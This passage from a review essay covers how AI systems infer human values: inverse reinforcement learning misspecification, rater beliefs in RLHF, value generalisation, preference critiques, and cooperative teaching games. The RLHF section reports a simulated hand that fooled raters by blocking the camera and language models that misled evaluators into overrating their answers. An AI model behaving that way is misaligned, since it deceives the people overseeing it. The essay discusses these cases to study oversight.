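The most pessimistic results come from two papers by Skalse and Abate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) works out which false assumptions each standard model can tolerate, given unlimited data. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates none. One that assumes noisy rationality can still find the best policy if the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often, even if the noise doesn't follow the usual formula. But if the learner also has to rank all the other policies correctly, it can only be wrong about β, the rationality parameter.

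This condition excludes many systematic errors. The tempted man at the canteen takes cake most often even though salad would be better for him, so a robot that assumes noisy rationality isn't guaranteed to learn what he values. The standard models also can't guarantee the right answer if their discount factor or their account of how actions change the world is wrong.

Even a small mistake about how a person discounts future rewards can cause a large mistake about their values. Skalse and Abate (2024) show this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means they rank all policies the same way, 1 means they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 means they are nearly unrelated. However slightly the learner's assumed discount factor differs from the person's, there are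 cases where the reward function it infers is at least about 0.5 from the true one.

Suppose a reward function gives Ben 900 points for entering a shop and subtracts 1,000 when he leaves one step later. With a discount factor of 0.90, the later loss counts as 900, so the visit is worth zero. A robot that assumes 0.90 can't tell this reward function from one without the gain and loss, because Ben would behave the same way under both. If his real factor is 0.91, the later loss counts as 910 and the visit is worth −10, which outweighs an ordinary reason for going in, such as a tin of tuna worth 1 point. Multiplying the gain and loss by a thousand would make the error a thousand times larger.

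Nobody wants things in this pattern, but the proof considers every possible reward function, including very odd ones, and one bad case is enough for a model to fail. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the candidates to plausible reward functions could remove some of these failures, but the designers would need to be sure they hadn't excluded the true one. A robot that chooses between a few sensible descriptions of Ben's tastes is much less likely to have this problem than one that can assign any reward value to any event.

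Hong and colleagues get a better result largely because they assume that exactly one reward function fits the data best, which removes the ambiguity in the shop example. Skalse and Abate reply that this assumption fails in most real cases. The papers also measure mistakes differently. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between the numbers in the two reward functions, which can be tiny even when the functions lead to opposite actions. If one function gives tuna 0.001 and the other −0.001, a robot would fetch the tuna under the first and avoid it under the second.

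I think the optimistic result is the better guide when designers already know roughly what a person might want and only have to estimate a few quantities. Nobody has a short list of possibilities for human values in general, so the pessimistic results are harder to dismiss there.

### When people judge something they only partly see

A learner's model of a person can also be wrong about what the person thinks the machine has done. Companies train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' outputs, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rating is human behaviour too, and it is evidence of what the person values only if the learner correctly models what the person thought they were rating.

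*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) uses an example from 2017 in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, but it appeared to be holding the ball, so the viewers approved. A learner that treats this approval as accurate learns to put its hand in front of the ball. If it accounts for the viewers' mistaken belief, it can instead learn that they want it to grasp the ball.

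Lang and Forré describe each thing the machine does by a list of features, such as how firmly it grasps the ball. To calculate a person's rating, they multiply how strongly the person believes each feature is present by how much the person values it, then add the results. Suppose a viewer values a grasp at 1 and a scratched table at −2. The machine's hand misses the ball and scratches the table, but he believes he saw a clean grasp, so he rates it 1 even though its true value to him is −2.

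Given his beliefs, a learner can infer from this rating that a grasp is worth 1, but not what a scratch is worth. If he rates a second video −1 after noticing both a grasp and a scratch in it, the learner can calculate that a scratch is worth −2. More generally, Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs about everything he sees vary enough to cover the combinations of features that can occur. If the camera never shows the table, more ratings won't resolve the ambiguity.

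This is a strong assumption, because the learner must know everything about how the person forms ratings except how much he values each feature. An earlier paper by Lang and colleagues (2024) was even more demanding. According to Lang and Forré, it represented a person's belief as a probability for every possible sequence of events, and showed in toy examples that modelling such beliefs could help. Lang and Forré think people are more likely to judge by a few general features.

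They also show that the model of the person's beliefs doesn't have to be exact. It can use different features from the true model, as long as it can represent every set of values and ratings that the true model allows. If it also leaves no ambiguity, the learner can use it in place of the true one. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, if researchers can translate those into human concepts. No experiment has tested this proposal yet.

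The problem seems likely to grow as AI systems do work that people can't easily check. Lang and Forré cite a 2024 study in which language models misled people with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs. Ben's robot could also mislead him by bringing him a tin of anchovies in a tuna wrapper. If he thanks it before opening the tin, the robot should learn that he likes tuna.

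### When a poor model is better than none

The predictions of Shah's learner without the initial training suggest that a poor model of Ben's mind does little harm if the robot only has to fill the basket as he would. A clone would often do just as well.

A poor model is more useful when the robot has to pursue Ben's aims in an unfamiliar shop. If the robot assumes that he is roughly rational, it has something to look for when the shelves are different. In the driving experiment by Swamy and colleagues, even a wrong theory of the driver did at least as well as none, though partly by luck. The grid-world results also suggest that a crude model can work well if it allows for noise and Ben's goal is still clear despite his mistakes. It may still fail in cases like that of the short-sighted walker, who never reached the larger reward because he couldn't see it.

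A poor model of Ben can easily be worse than none when a robot tries to correct his mistakes. If the robot mistakes his habit of grabbing tins at eye level for a love of anchovies, it may confidently bring him anchovies from shops where he would have found the tuna himself. A robot that copied Ben would stay close to what he does, and one that kept its prior about his tastes might ask him. To do better than either, the robot probably needs to know roughly what kind of mistake Ben makes.

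A learner can also consider several explanations of a person's behaviour at once, as the one built by Evans and colleagues does. The student's assistant could leave her draft alone if it took both possibilities seriously, because deleting the draft makes sense only if she enjoys rewriting it and would be a disaster if she misjudged the time.

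## Extending inferred values to situations nobody demonstrated

However well a robot models Ben's mistakes, it will only see him act on a small part of what he cares about. He has never had to deal with a scorpion in his bedroom, but he would surely rather not have one there. The values people can show or state are a subset of the values they have, and a robot could get that whole subset right and still be wrong about everything outside it. De Font-Reaulx, who gives the scorpion example, calls this the value generalisation problem.

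The problem gets worse as machines become more capable. A system that chooses the next song only has to predict how people feel about songs, but one that could release a new technology would have to predict how they feel about consequences nobody has seen. This is harder because people don't value everything in proportion to the pleasure it brings. They value burgers, national holidays, freedom of speech and the survival of the tiger, which have no obvious common measure.

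### Values as means to other values

De Font-Reaulx thinks the rest of a person's values are more predictable than this list suggests, because people value many things as means to other things. His example is Miriam, who wants to avoid flu and believes that a vaccine would help. A learner that knows both facts can infer that she values being vaccinated, even if it has never seen her get a vaccine. It can also infer from seeing her get a flu shot that she wants to avoid flu, but this inference is less secure, since she may have gone because her employer insisted.

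He gives a formula for the value of any outcome o:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is what the outcome is worth to the person for its own sake, and the xᵢ are the other outcomes it affects. The impact on each one is the difference between two expected values, one if o happens and one if it doesn't:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) · P(x | o) + V(not x) · P(not x | o)] − [V(x) · P(x | not o) + V(not x) · P(not x | not o)]

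Suppose having flu is worth −100 to Miriam and not having it is worth 0. She puts her risk at 0.05 with the vaccine and 0.20 without it.

- With the vaccine: −100 × 0.05 + 0 × 0.95 = −5
- Without it: −100 × 0.20 + 0 × 0.80 = −20
- Impact: −5 − (−20) = 15

If she doesn't care about being vaccinated for its own sake, the vaccination is worth 15 to her. If she dislikes needles, with an r of −3, it is worth 12. If she thinks she is already immune, it is worth nothing.

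The probabilities in the formula are Miriam's own estimates. If she believed that the vaccine raised her risk to 0.30, vaccination would be worth −10 to her, whatever her doctor thought. A robot that used the true risks instead would get her wishes wrong, although it might still give her good medical advice. Means-end inference therefore requires modelling at the beliefs level as well as the goals level.

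The probabilities also have to describe what vaccination would cause. Miriam may think that vaccinated people wash their hands more. Some of their good health would then come from handwashing, and a flu shot wouldn't give her that benefit. De Font-Reaulx handles this by treating o as an intervention, the same fix that helped the learner with the prize and the frog.

In longer chains, the formula can count the same value twice. Suppose Miriam minds flu only because it would make her miss a concert, and missing it is worth −100 to her. She is certain to miss it if she has flu and certain to go if she doesn't. Taken literally, the formula gives flu a value of −100 and no flu a value of +100, because it scores each by its difference from the other. Vaccination then comes out at 30 instead of 15. Designers can avoid this by fixing the value of "no flu" at zero.

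The method can derive only the values of means, so a learner still has to find out the ends some other way. A learner who knows that Ben eats tuna for pleasure can't infer from that whether he would enjoy mackerel. De Font-Reaulx cites a large body of neuroscience suggesting that the brain calculates expected values in a common currency. This evidence supports the idea that people weigh consequences, but it doesn't show how many of their values are means and how many are ends.

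### Mistaking a means for an end

De Font-Reaulx thinks researchers have missed these links because the utility functions in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) leave out why a person values something. An IRL learner that sees Miriam get a flu shot may infer that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself. It would predict her next flu shot as well as a learner that had inferred her reason for getting one. But it could not predict whether she would want a new antiviral pill, and it might keep booking flu shots for her after she became immune.

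This is a fair criticism of some learners, but IRL doesn't have to make the mistake. In reinforcement learning, the reward can depend on an outcome, and the planner then works out which actions lead to it. If the designers let the reward depend on having flu and give the learner a model of how vaccines work, it can represent Miriam's values correctly. A love of vaccination and a fear of flu would both still explain her flu shot, but seeing her turn one down once she was immune would settle the matter. A more serious problem arises when the features the designers chose don't include what she cares about. De Font-Reaulx accepts that reinforcement learning already has the basic tools, namely models of how the world works, and wants researchers to build them into IRL.

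### An onion for the other chef

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tried to apply a value inferred in one setting to others. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Each player controlled a chef in the left half of a kitchen and had 60 seconds to deliver as many onion soups as possible. The chef in the right half had to walk much further for onions. Players could help by leaving an onion on a counter between the two halves, though this took time away from their own soups. Players didn't know that the other chef was a program, which called for help whenever it passed the counter empty-handed.

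In the first round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered and White players 0.14. The standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21, so the groups overlapped a lot. Men also shared more than women, and 48% of the Latino players were men, compared with 22% of the White players. Oliveira and colleagues report that the difference between Latino and White players nevertheless remained significant.

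The players then swapped sides for a round. Half met a program that gave them onions, and the other half met one that kept everything. When they returned to the left in the third round, those who had received help shared about twice as many onions per soup as they had at first, while the others hardly changed. The change after one minute of receiving help was larger than the original gap between the groups. Some of what the game measured may therefore have been a response to the last player they met rather than a lasting value.

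Oliveira and colleagues used only the first round for the learning stage. They cut it into 2,958 stretches of play, each running from when a player picked up an onion to when the player put it down. The player shared the onion in 476 of these. The researchers then used an IRL method to fit a reward function to each group's play. Its inputs were 18 hand-chosen numbers, such as where the chef stood relative to the stove and whether the other chef had an onion. On a scale where having onions in one's own pot was worth 1, the other chef having an onion was worth 0.27 in the reward function learned from Latino players and 0.08 in the one learned from White players.

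The first transfer test applied the same reward functions to six new kitchens without further training. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more in two, and about the same number in one. In all six, the reward function learned from Latino players gave sharing a higher reward relative to cooking, measured as the average learned reward along a sharing path divided by the average along a cooking path. This ratio measures only the rewards assigned in the new kitchens, which is weaker evidence than counting the onions agents handed over.

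The second test replaced the kitchen with a donation task. One agent starts with 5 units of money and a poorer agent starts with 2. At each of 100 steps, the richer agent either keeps its money or donates one unit, and both agents lose 1 or 2 units to expenses. The richer agent is paid at intervals. Its pay averages about 1.25 units a step and its expenses average 1.2, so it has little to spare. The poorer agent receives only 2 units each payday.

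To connect the two tasks, Oliveira and colleagues treated "the other chef has an onion" as a case of "the other agent has the resource", and "onions in my pot" as a case of "I have the resource". They kept the learned reward values of 0.27, 0.08 and 1, and added a penalty for running out of money. The agent with the Latino players' values donated more often than the agent with the White players' values. Both agents tended to give when they had plenty and the other agent had run out.

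This shows that a reward function can be used where the original actions make no sense. The donation task has no stove, so a clone that had learned when to walk to the stove would have nothing to do. But the researchers themselves supplied the hard part of generalising, which is the step from onions to money. Once they had given one agent more than three times as much reward for the other's solvency, that agent was always likely to donate more.

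Oliveira and colleagues grant that supervised copying would also reproduce each group's average behaviour in the original game. They claim that IRL has the advantage in new situations, but they report no copying baseline for either transfer test. They could have tested a copying model in the six new kitchens, where the controls and the goal were the same. A crude comparison is possible even in the donation task. If a researcher may link onions to money by hand, a copying model could use the same link and give away money as often as the group gave away onions. It would probably choose worse moments to give, but that is a guess until somebody tests it.

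It is also unclear whether either agent gives as people would, because no human players took part in the donation task. Oliveira and colleagues say that a mismatch would mean their AI was culturally misaligned. They mention a study in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the researcher framed it as a local gift-giving tradition. Framing can matter to people even when the sums stay the same, but neither of the two features carried over from the kitchen could represent it.

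The experiment didn't measure the players' beliefs or intentions, so it couldn't distinguish a player who never noticed the calls for help from one who noticed and didn't care. A player who shared may have wanted the other chef to do well, or may have hoped for an onion in return. The reward function leaves out these differences and treats the other chef's possession of an onion as good in itself, which is the mistake de Font-Reaulx describes. An agent with that reward function might keep passing onions to a chef whose pot was full, when a generous person would stop.

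### Predicting preferences without the reasons

A learner might not need the reasons if it has data on enough people. De Font-Reaulx concedes that Spotify can use correlations between listeners to predict whether someone will like a band they have never heard. He also points to work by Earp and colleagues on predicting what incapacitated patients would want, which is a harder case because the patient can't correct a wrong guess.

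He doubts this will work for everything people care about. Many choices depend on personal circumstances that have no close match in the population, and unprecedented events have no earlier cases to learn from. The second objection is stronger. Still, one of his own examples weakens his case. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, and he infers this from the cousin's interest in staying healthy. A statistical learner would reach the same conclusion because hardly anybody wants one.

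Large-scale prediction has had some practical success. The Google Maps system that Rawat and Rust describe improved routes without an account of why each person was travelling. Language models go further because they learn from text in which people often explain why they want things. GPT-4o did fairly well on Zhang and colleagues' stories without an explicit planner, and a model like this may be able to work out that somebody who fears flu would want a new antiviral pill, even though no designer gave it a formula for connecting means to ends. That would be evidence that designers don't need to build in such reasoning, but the model may still use it, having learned it from the text.

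*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, February 2026) shows how good predictions can hide a wrong account of what somebody values. It treats a value system as a set of weights on named values. In its example, a driver cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability. A short trip through a congested city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, which gives a weighted total of 2 × −1.8 − 2.0 = −5.6. A motorway trip scores −2.1 and −1.2, which gives −5.4. The driver takes the motorway, even though it scores worse on efficiency, which he cares about more.

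The learner first learns what each value means in practice from comparisons of how much better one route is than another for a value such as sustainability. It then uses IRL to infer the weight an agent gives each value from the routes the agent takes. In a simulation of firefighters who balance professional caution against saving lives at any cost, this method recovered the weights almost exactly, estimating 0.2 and 0.8 as 0.201 and 0.800.

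The learner did less well on a simulated road network modelled on part of Shanghai. One agent gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency, but the learner inferred weights of 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447 respectively. It still chose the same routes as the agent, and it predicted which of two random routes the agent would prefer about 95% of the time. Fuel use and travel time tend to rise and fall together on these roads, so the learner couldn't separate the agent's weight on one from its weight on the other. More trips wouldn't have helped, because Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues had already given the learner each agent's whole policy.

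The error would matter on a road where the usual link between speed and fuel use did not hold. Suppose a new road saves one unit of time, burns four more units of fuel and is just as comfortable. The agent would take it, since it cares about time and not fuel. The learner would count 0.447 for the time saved and subtract 4 × 0.148 = 0.592 for the fuel, so it would predict that the agent stays on the old road. A population-level predictor has the same weakness. It does well as long as the correlations in its data hold, but they often stop holding in new situations.

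Even these results came under favourable conditions. The agents were programs that chose by their values alone, the researchers named the relevant values in advance, and all the agents agreed on what each value meant. A companion paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), presents a method that learns a separate set of weights for each cluster of agents with similar preferences. Such a method might place a newcomer in a cluster after a few choices, then predict the newcomer's other choices from those of the cluster's members. This would combine population statistics with an explicit account of values, though so far the evidence for it also comes from synthetic environments.

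### Preferences as a stand-in for values

Most of these methods learn which of two options a person would choose, and treat that as learning the person's values. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this the preferentist approach. They object that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, often at the moment of choosing, so a list of preferences leaves out the reasons and values behind them.

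It leaves out what philosophers call thick concepts, words such as "cruel" or "loyal" that describe something and judge it at the same time. Suppose Ben pays extra for line-caught tuna because he thinks trawling is cruel. A robot can make a good guess about what he will think of eggs from caged hens if it has learned that he objects to cruelty and roughly what he counts as cruel, but not if it has only learned to give the expensive tin a higher score. This kind of generalisation depends on knowing which concepts Ben uses, as Rane and colleagues argued. It isn't reasoning from means to ends, because avoiding caged eggs isn't a way of getting line-caught tuna.

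Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also deny that people can always rank their options. Ben may be unable to say whether he would rather take a better job abroad or stay near his elderly father. If a small pay rise wouldn't settle the question, he isn't indifferent between the two either. A reward function gives each option a number, so it can represent only a preference or an exact tie, and Ben has neither. De Font-Reaulx's formula has the same problem. It keeps the reasons that a utility function loses, but it still puts everything a person cares about on one scale.

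*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that the usual ways of correcting preferences depend on outside ideas. Economists may exclude choices made under addiction, for example, or "launder" preferences to remove biases. Somebody first has to decide what counts as an addiction or a bias, and the preferences don't settle that. This is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's point about normative assumptions, except that here the assumptions also concern what is good for a person.

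The preferentist approach seems to be common. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. They found that 79% of the papers never define or describe values, 82% use preferences as a substitute for values, and 87% use some form of utility maximisation. These figures probably overstate how common the approach is in the field as a whole, because the search began with four well-known papers, all about training systems on human preferences or feedback, and collected work that cited them. The readers agreed about 86% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences, but only 53% of the time on whether its idea of values was thick or thin, a distinction important to the criticism.

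A defender of preferences can reply that a machine has to act, and that choosing one tin over another requires some kind of ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly agree. They think learned rewards can work for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values, and grocery shopping is probably one. For a general assistant, they would have it aim to meet the standards of a good assistant rather than satisfy the person's preferences, and the people affected would have to agree on those standards. Such an assistant would still need to understand Ben's reasons when he asked for advice about the job abroad, but it wouldn't have to calculate which choice he secretly preferred.

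## Demonstrations by people who know they are watched

So far Ben has shopped as if he were alone. If he knows that the robot will do next week's shopping, he might pick up the anchovies, shake his head, put them back and only then take the tuna. Going straight to the tuna would be quicker, but the robot would learn less about the anchovies. A robot that assumed he was just shopping would have to treat the detour as a mistake. To recognise it as a lesson, the robot needs the fifth level of modelling, which represents how the person sees the observer.

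### Showing and doing

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, tested whether people change their behaviour in this way. In one experiment, 58 people moved through a grid of coloured tiles towards a goal. They knew whether each of the three colours was safe or would lose them two points. Half simply played for points. The researchers told the other half that somebody would watch their path and then cross a different grid, and that they would earn that person's points as a bonus.

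People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. People demonstrating it wandered over the safe colours and often looped back. They returned to a tile they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the other group. Both groups earned about the same number of points, because extra steps on safe tiles didn't lose any. The experiment shows that people will take a longer route to teach, but it doesn't show how many points they would give up to do so.

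In another experiment, people walked to one of three possible goals. Reaching the goal was enough to identify it, but people who were showing an observer which goal it was still tended to choose paths that ruled out the others early. They did so on 1.82 of every three trials that offered such a path, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task.

Ho and colleagues model a teacher as somebody who imagines an observer doing inverse planning:

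P(path | reward) ∝ P(observer infers that reward | path)^α

The higher α is, the more closely the teacher sticks to the most informative paths. The same principle explains why 2, 18 and 202 are better examples of even numbers than 2, 2 and 2, although both sets are correct.

The researchers then gave the recorded paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm, which recovered the rewards more accurately when people were showing the task than when they were just doing it. The algorithm assumed that everyone was just doing the task, so the benefit came entirely from the demonstrators, who had thought about what an observer would conclude.

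Humans may be better prepared to learn from teaching than this algorithm was. In their theory of natural pedagogy, Csibra and Gergely propose that infants are prepared from early on to learn from people who address them. When an adult makes eye contact and speaks to a baby directly, the baby expects to learn something general, such as what a kind of object is for. Critics reply that eye contact and a special tone of voice may just hold a baby's attention, so the baby could learn more without recognising that anybody meant to teach. Ho, Cushman and colleagues propose a more demanding account, in which a pause or an exaggerated movement has a special meaning only because both people understand that the actor is trying to convey something.

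### Why the expert's way is not the best lesson

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation as a game played by a human and a robot. Both are rewarded according to the human's reward function, so a robot that sees a person make coffee has no reason to want coffee for itself. Only the human knows the reward function, so the robot has to infer it from what she does. Both score higher once the robot knows what she wants, so she has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn without being told to.

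In the paper's example, a woman wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot works alone and can make either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples.

- If she makes two staples, they are worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. The robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. The total is 46.92.
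- If she makes one of each, they are worth 1. The robot infers that she likes both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total is 51.

She should make one of each, giving up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later. Somebody working alone would do this only if θ were exactly 0.5, but with the robot watching, it is the better choice for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. Her demonstration is slightly false, since she doesn't like the two equally, but it is a good lesson because it leads the robot to do the right thing afterwards.

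Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared expert and teaching demonstrations in a simulated navigation task with 500 random sets of rewards. In the case they illustrate, the expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The teacher visited both good areas. Across all 500 sets, robots that had watched the teacher later chose better actions than robots that had watched the expert, even though they used ordinary IRL. But the teacher was a program that knew how the robot learned, and Ben may not know that.

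### When each side models the other

If people do teach, a robot can learn more from each action by expecting them to. Suppose Ben is making either soup, which needs tomatoes and bread, or salad, which needs tomatoes, bread and spinach. The robot assigns equal probability to each, and Ben starts by slicing the bread.

1. If Ben isn't thinking about the robot, he starts with any ingredient he needs. He slices bread first with probability 1/2 for soup and 1/3 for salad. A robot that reads him this way gives soup a probability of 0.60.
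2. Ben can foresee this. If he wanted salad, chopping spinach would settle the matter, while slicing bread would leave the robot at only 0.40 for salad. If he chooses actions in proportion to how well they get the message across, he starts a salad with bread only 22% of the time. He still starts a soup with bread half the time.
3. A robot that expects Ben to reason like this gives soup a probability of 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.22) ≈ 0.69.
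4. Ben can foresee that as well, and the robot can foresee that he will. Repeating the calculation gives 0.72, and the numbers eventually settle at 0.75.

The robot has learned something from the spinach that Ben left alone. The reasoning can also stop at this last step, because at 0.75 Ben's way of choosing and the robot's way of interpreting him fit each other, and further thought changes neither.

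*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to whole cooking tasks. The human in its model cares about the robot's beliefs only because they affect the meal. She considers how each action would change those beliefs, what the robot would do next, and how likely the two of them would then be to finish the right meal. She is noisily rational, and the robot interprets her actions accordingly. The researchers solved the game by working backwards from the end of the task.

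They compared this with a standard setup in which the human acts as if the robot weren't learning and the robot uses ordinary IRL. With four possible recipes, the pairs cooked the right one this often:

| How reliably the human chooses | Standard IRL | Each models the other |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The advantage nearly disappears when the human is erratic. The comparison also changes both players at once, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the human teaching and how much from the robot expecting to be taught. The simulated human behaved exactly as the robot assumed, and she knew what the robot believed, which Ben would have to guess.

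A human and a robot can communicate through more than one convention. Fisac and colleagues imagine a human with a red and a blue button and a robot that can fetch a red or a blue object. Pressing the blue button to request the red object works if both expect it. People tend to match the colors, but a robot that had learned the opposite convention in simulation would be useless to someone who did.

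*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve such games and reports the same pattern of teaching and interpretation in larger problems. Finding the best pair of strategies is still intractable in general. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) describes learning methods for the special case of communication games, in which one player's behaviour changes more steadily than the other's. This arrangement also seems sensible for Ben's kitchen, since he will find it hard to teach a robot that changes how it interprets him every day.

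### Robots that learn during the task

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested a fifth-level learner with real people. Each participant commanded three robot scouts looking for a safe path across a map of 20 by 20 tiles. The researchers assigned each participant weights for four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring and collecting resources. The scouts weren't given the weights. They proposed moves, and the participant accepted or rejected each one.

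The scouts updated their estimate in two steps. The first relied on the assumption that people accept proposals that serve their goals. The second compared the person's combination of answers with others they could have given, on the assumption that a helpful person picks the answers that will do most to correct the scouts' estimate.

The analysis covered 135 students in three groups of 45. One group saw only proposals, another also saw a brief reason for each, and the last saw a full explanation that included the scouts' estimate of what the person cared about. Yuan and colleagues report that in all the groups the scouts ranked at least 60% of the goals' importance correctly by a quarter of the way through the game, which took about 16 rounds of feedback in total.

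This is fast but not very accurate. The rank correlation between the scouts' estimates and the true weights was 0.2 with proposals only, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full ones. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.2 means that 60% of the pairs of goals are in the right order, and 0.5 means that 75% are, compared with 50% for guessing.

All three groups had the same scouts, so the experiment can't show whether the second step helped. People did give more useful feedback when the scouts explained themselves. Participants who saw only proposals did not get better at judging what the scouts believed, which would make it hard to correct the scouts. The researchers also assigned the weights as a mission, so nobody had to reveal anything they personally cared about.

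More recent work calls games of this kind "assistance games". In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one in Minecraft, where a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, while earlier studies used fewer than 20. The assistant predicts the finished house and the person's next actions, then searches for moves that would help.

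To train their AI assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated person. They recorded five people over 18 building sessions, half of them alone and half with an expert human assistant. In ten minutes, real people finished 80% of the house. Programs that planned for the best reward built far too quickly, finishing nearly all of it. A model trained to imitate the recorded people predicted individual actions well but finished only 41%, apparently because its errors compounded. The best simulated person combined imitation with planning and finished 75%.

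With this simulated person, the trained assistant built about 26% of the house and saved its partner around 65 actions out of 245. An assistant that imitated the human expert built about 3%. Real people rated the trained assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitator 1.7, and the human expert 4.0. The imitator learned from only nine sessions of expert help, so this is not a strong test of imitation in general.

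The successful assistant also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person removed one or two blocks, it removed the other extra blocks. The simulated person had no explicit representation of what the assistant knew. Training on how people build, including sessions with a helper, was enough to produce what looks like an understanding of teaching. Apparently, a robot can get some of the benefits of the fifth level without anyone explicitly designing that level into it.

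### Lessons that nobody meant to give

A robot that assumes people are teaching it can also mistake ordinary behaviour for teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that watches someone walk along a pavement and has to infer whether it may cross the grass. If the grass is allowed, an ordinary walker is equally likely to take either route, while a teacher would always cross the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both stay on the pavement.

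Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that the grass is allowed, then sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes she is an ordinary walker, lowers the probability to 1/3. A robot that assumes she is teaching lowers it to zero. If she was teaching, the literal robot is less sure than it should be that the grass is forbidden. If she was just walking, the other robot is certain that the grass is forbidden, which she never meant to convey, and no later walk on the pavement will correct it.

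Milli and Dragan prove that missing a lesson is never worse than imagining one, in any game where both players share the same payoff:

payoff(teacher, literal robot) ≥ payoff(ordinary person, literal robot) ≥ payoff(ordinary person, robot that expects a teacher)

The first inequality holds because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as an ordinary person does. The second holds because a literal robot is the best partner for an ordinary person. The proof therefore covers only people whose teaching helps. It also covers only the worst case, so a robot that expects teaching can still do better on average if most people teach. In the grass example, it does better on squared error when more than 60% of people are teachers.

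The evidence from real people is less favourable to the fifth level. Milli and Dragan tested both kinds of robot on the coloured-tile demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected. As the proof predicts, the robot that expected teaching did worse with ordinary players than the literal robot did with teachers. It also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, but that difference was not statistically significant.

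Part of the reason is that not everyone in the teaching group taught as the model assumes. The teaching model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the accuracy of the robot using the teaching model fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This doesn't fully explain the result, because at 90% that robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one. People must have departed from the model in other ways too.

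When the robot used a model that allowed for a mixture of teaching and ordinary play, it predicted people's movements much better, but its guesses about the rewards didn't improve. Shah and colleagues had found a similar gap between predicting actions and inferring rewards. A robot that has to learn what Ben wants therefore shouldn't trust its theory of how he teaches just because the theory fits his recorded behaviour better.

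### People who would rather not be understood

All these games assume that the person wants the robot to succeed. Ben might not want that if the supermarket owned the robot and used what it learned to set his prices.

Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, simulated a buyer and a seller in this position. The seller watches the buyer choose between an apple and an orange at different distances, then sets prices for both fruits, and the buyer has to buy one. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the distances and the prices. If a naive buyer walks 8 steps for an apple when an orange is 2 steps away, the seller can infer that the apple is worth at least 8 to him, and charges just under 8 for it.

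A buyer who foresees this will sometimes take the fruit he likes less. Suppose an apple worth 0.5 to him is 1 step away, an orange worth 9.5 is 9 steps away, and each step subtracts 1. He would net 0.5 from the orange and -0.5 from the apple. He takes the apple anyway, because the seller will then think he cares less about oranges and charge less for them later. An ordinary IRL learner would wrongly infer that he prefers apples.

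A seller who expects this trick ignores the choice of a very close fruit, since the buyer would take it whichever fruit he preferred. She still learns a lot when he walks a long way, because that would take a lot of effort for a bluff. Even a more sophisticated buyer can do little against her. In this game, each further level of reasoning about the other player therefore brought much less benefit than the last, while the computation required grew steeply. Misplaced scepticism also does harm. Alon and colleagues cite related simulations in which agents that expected too much cunning stopped trusting each other and both lost reward.

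No people took part, so the study doesn't show how often real shoppers would bluff, but it does show why they would want to. The buyer's theory of mind led to deception only because his interests conflicted with the seller's. If the two had shared a reward, the same ability would have made him a better teacher.

### When the fifth level pays for itself

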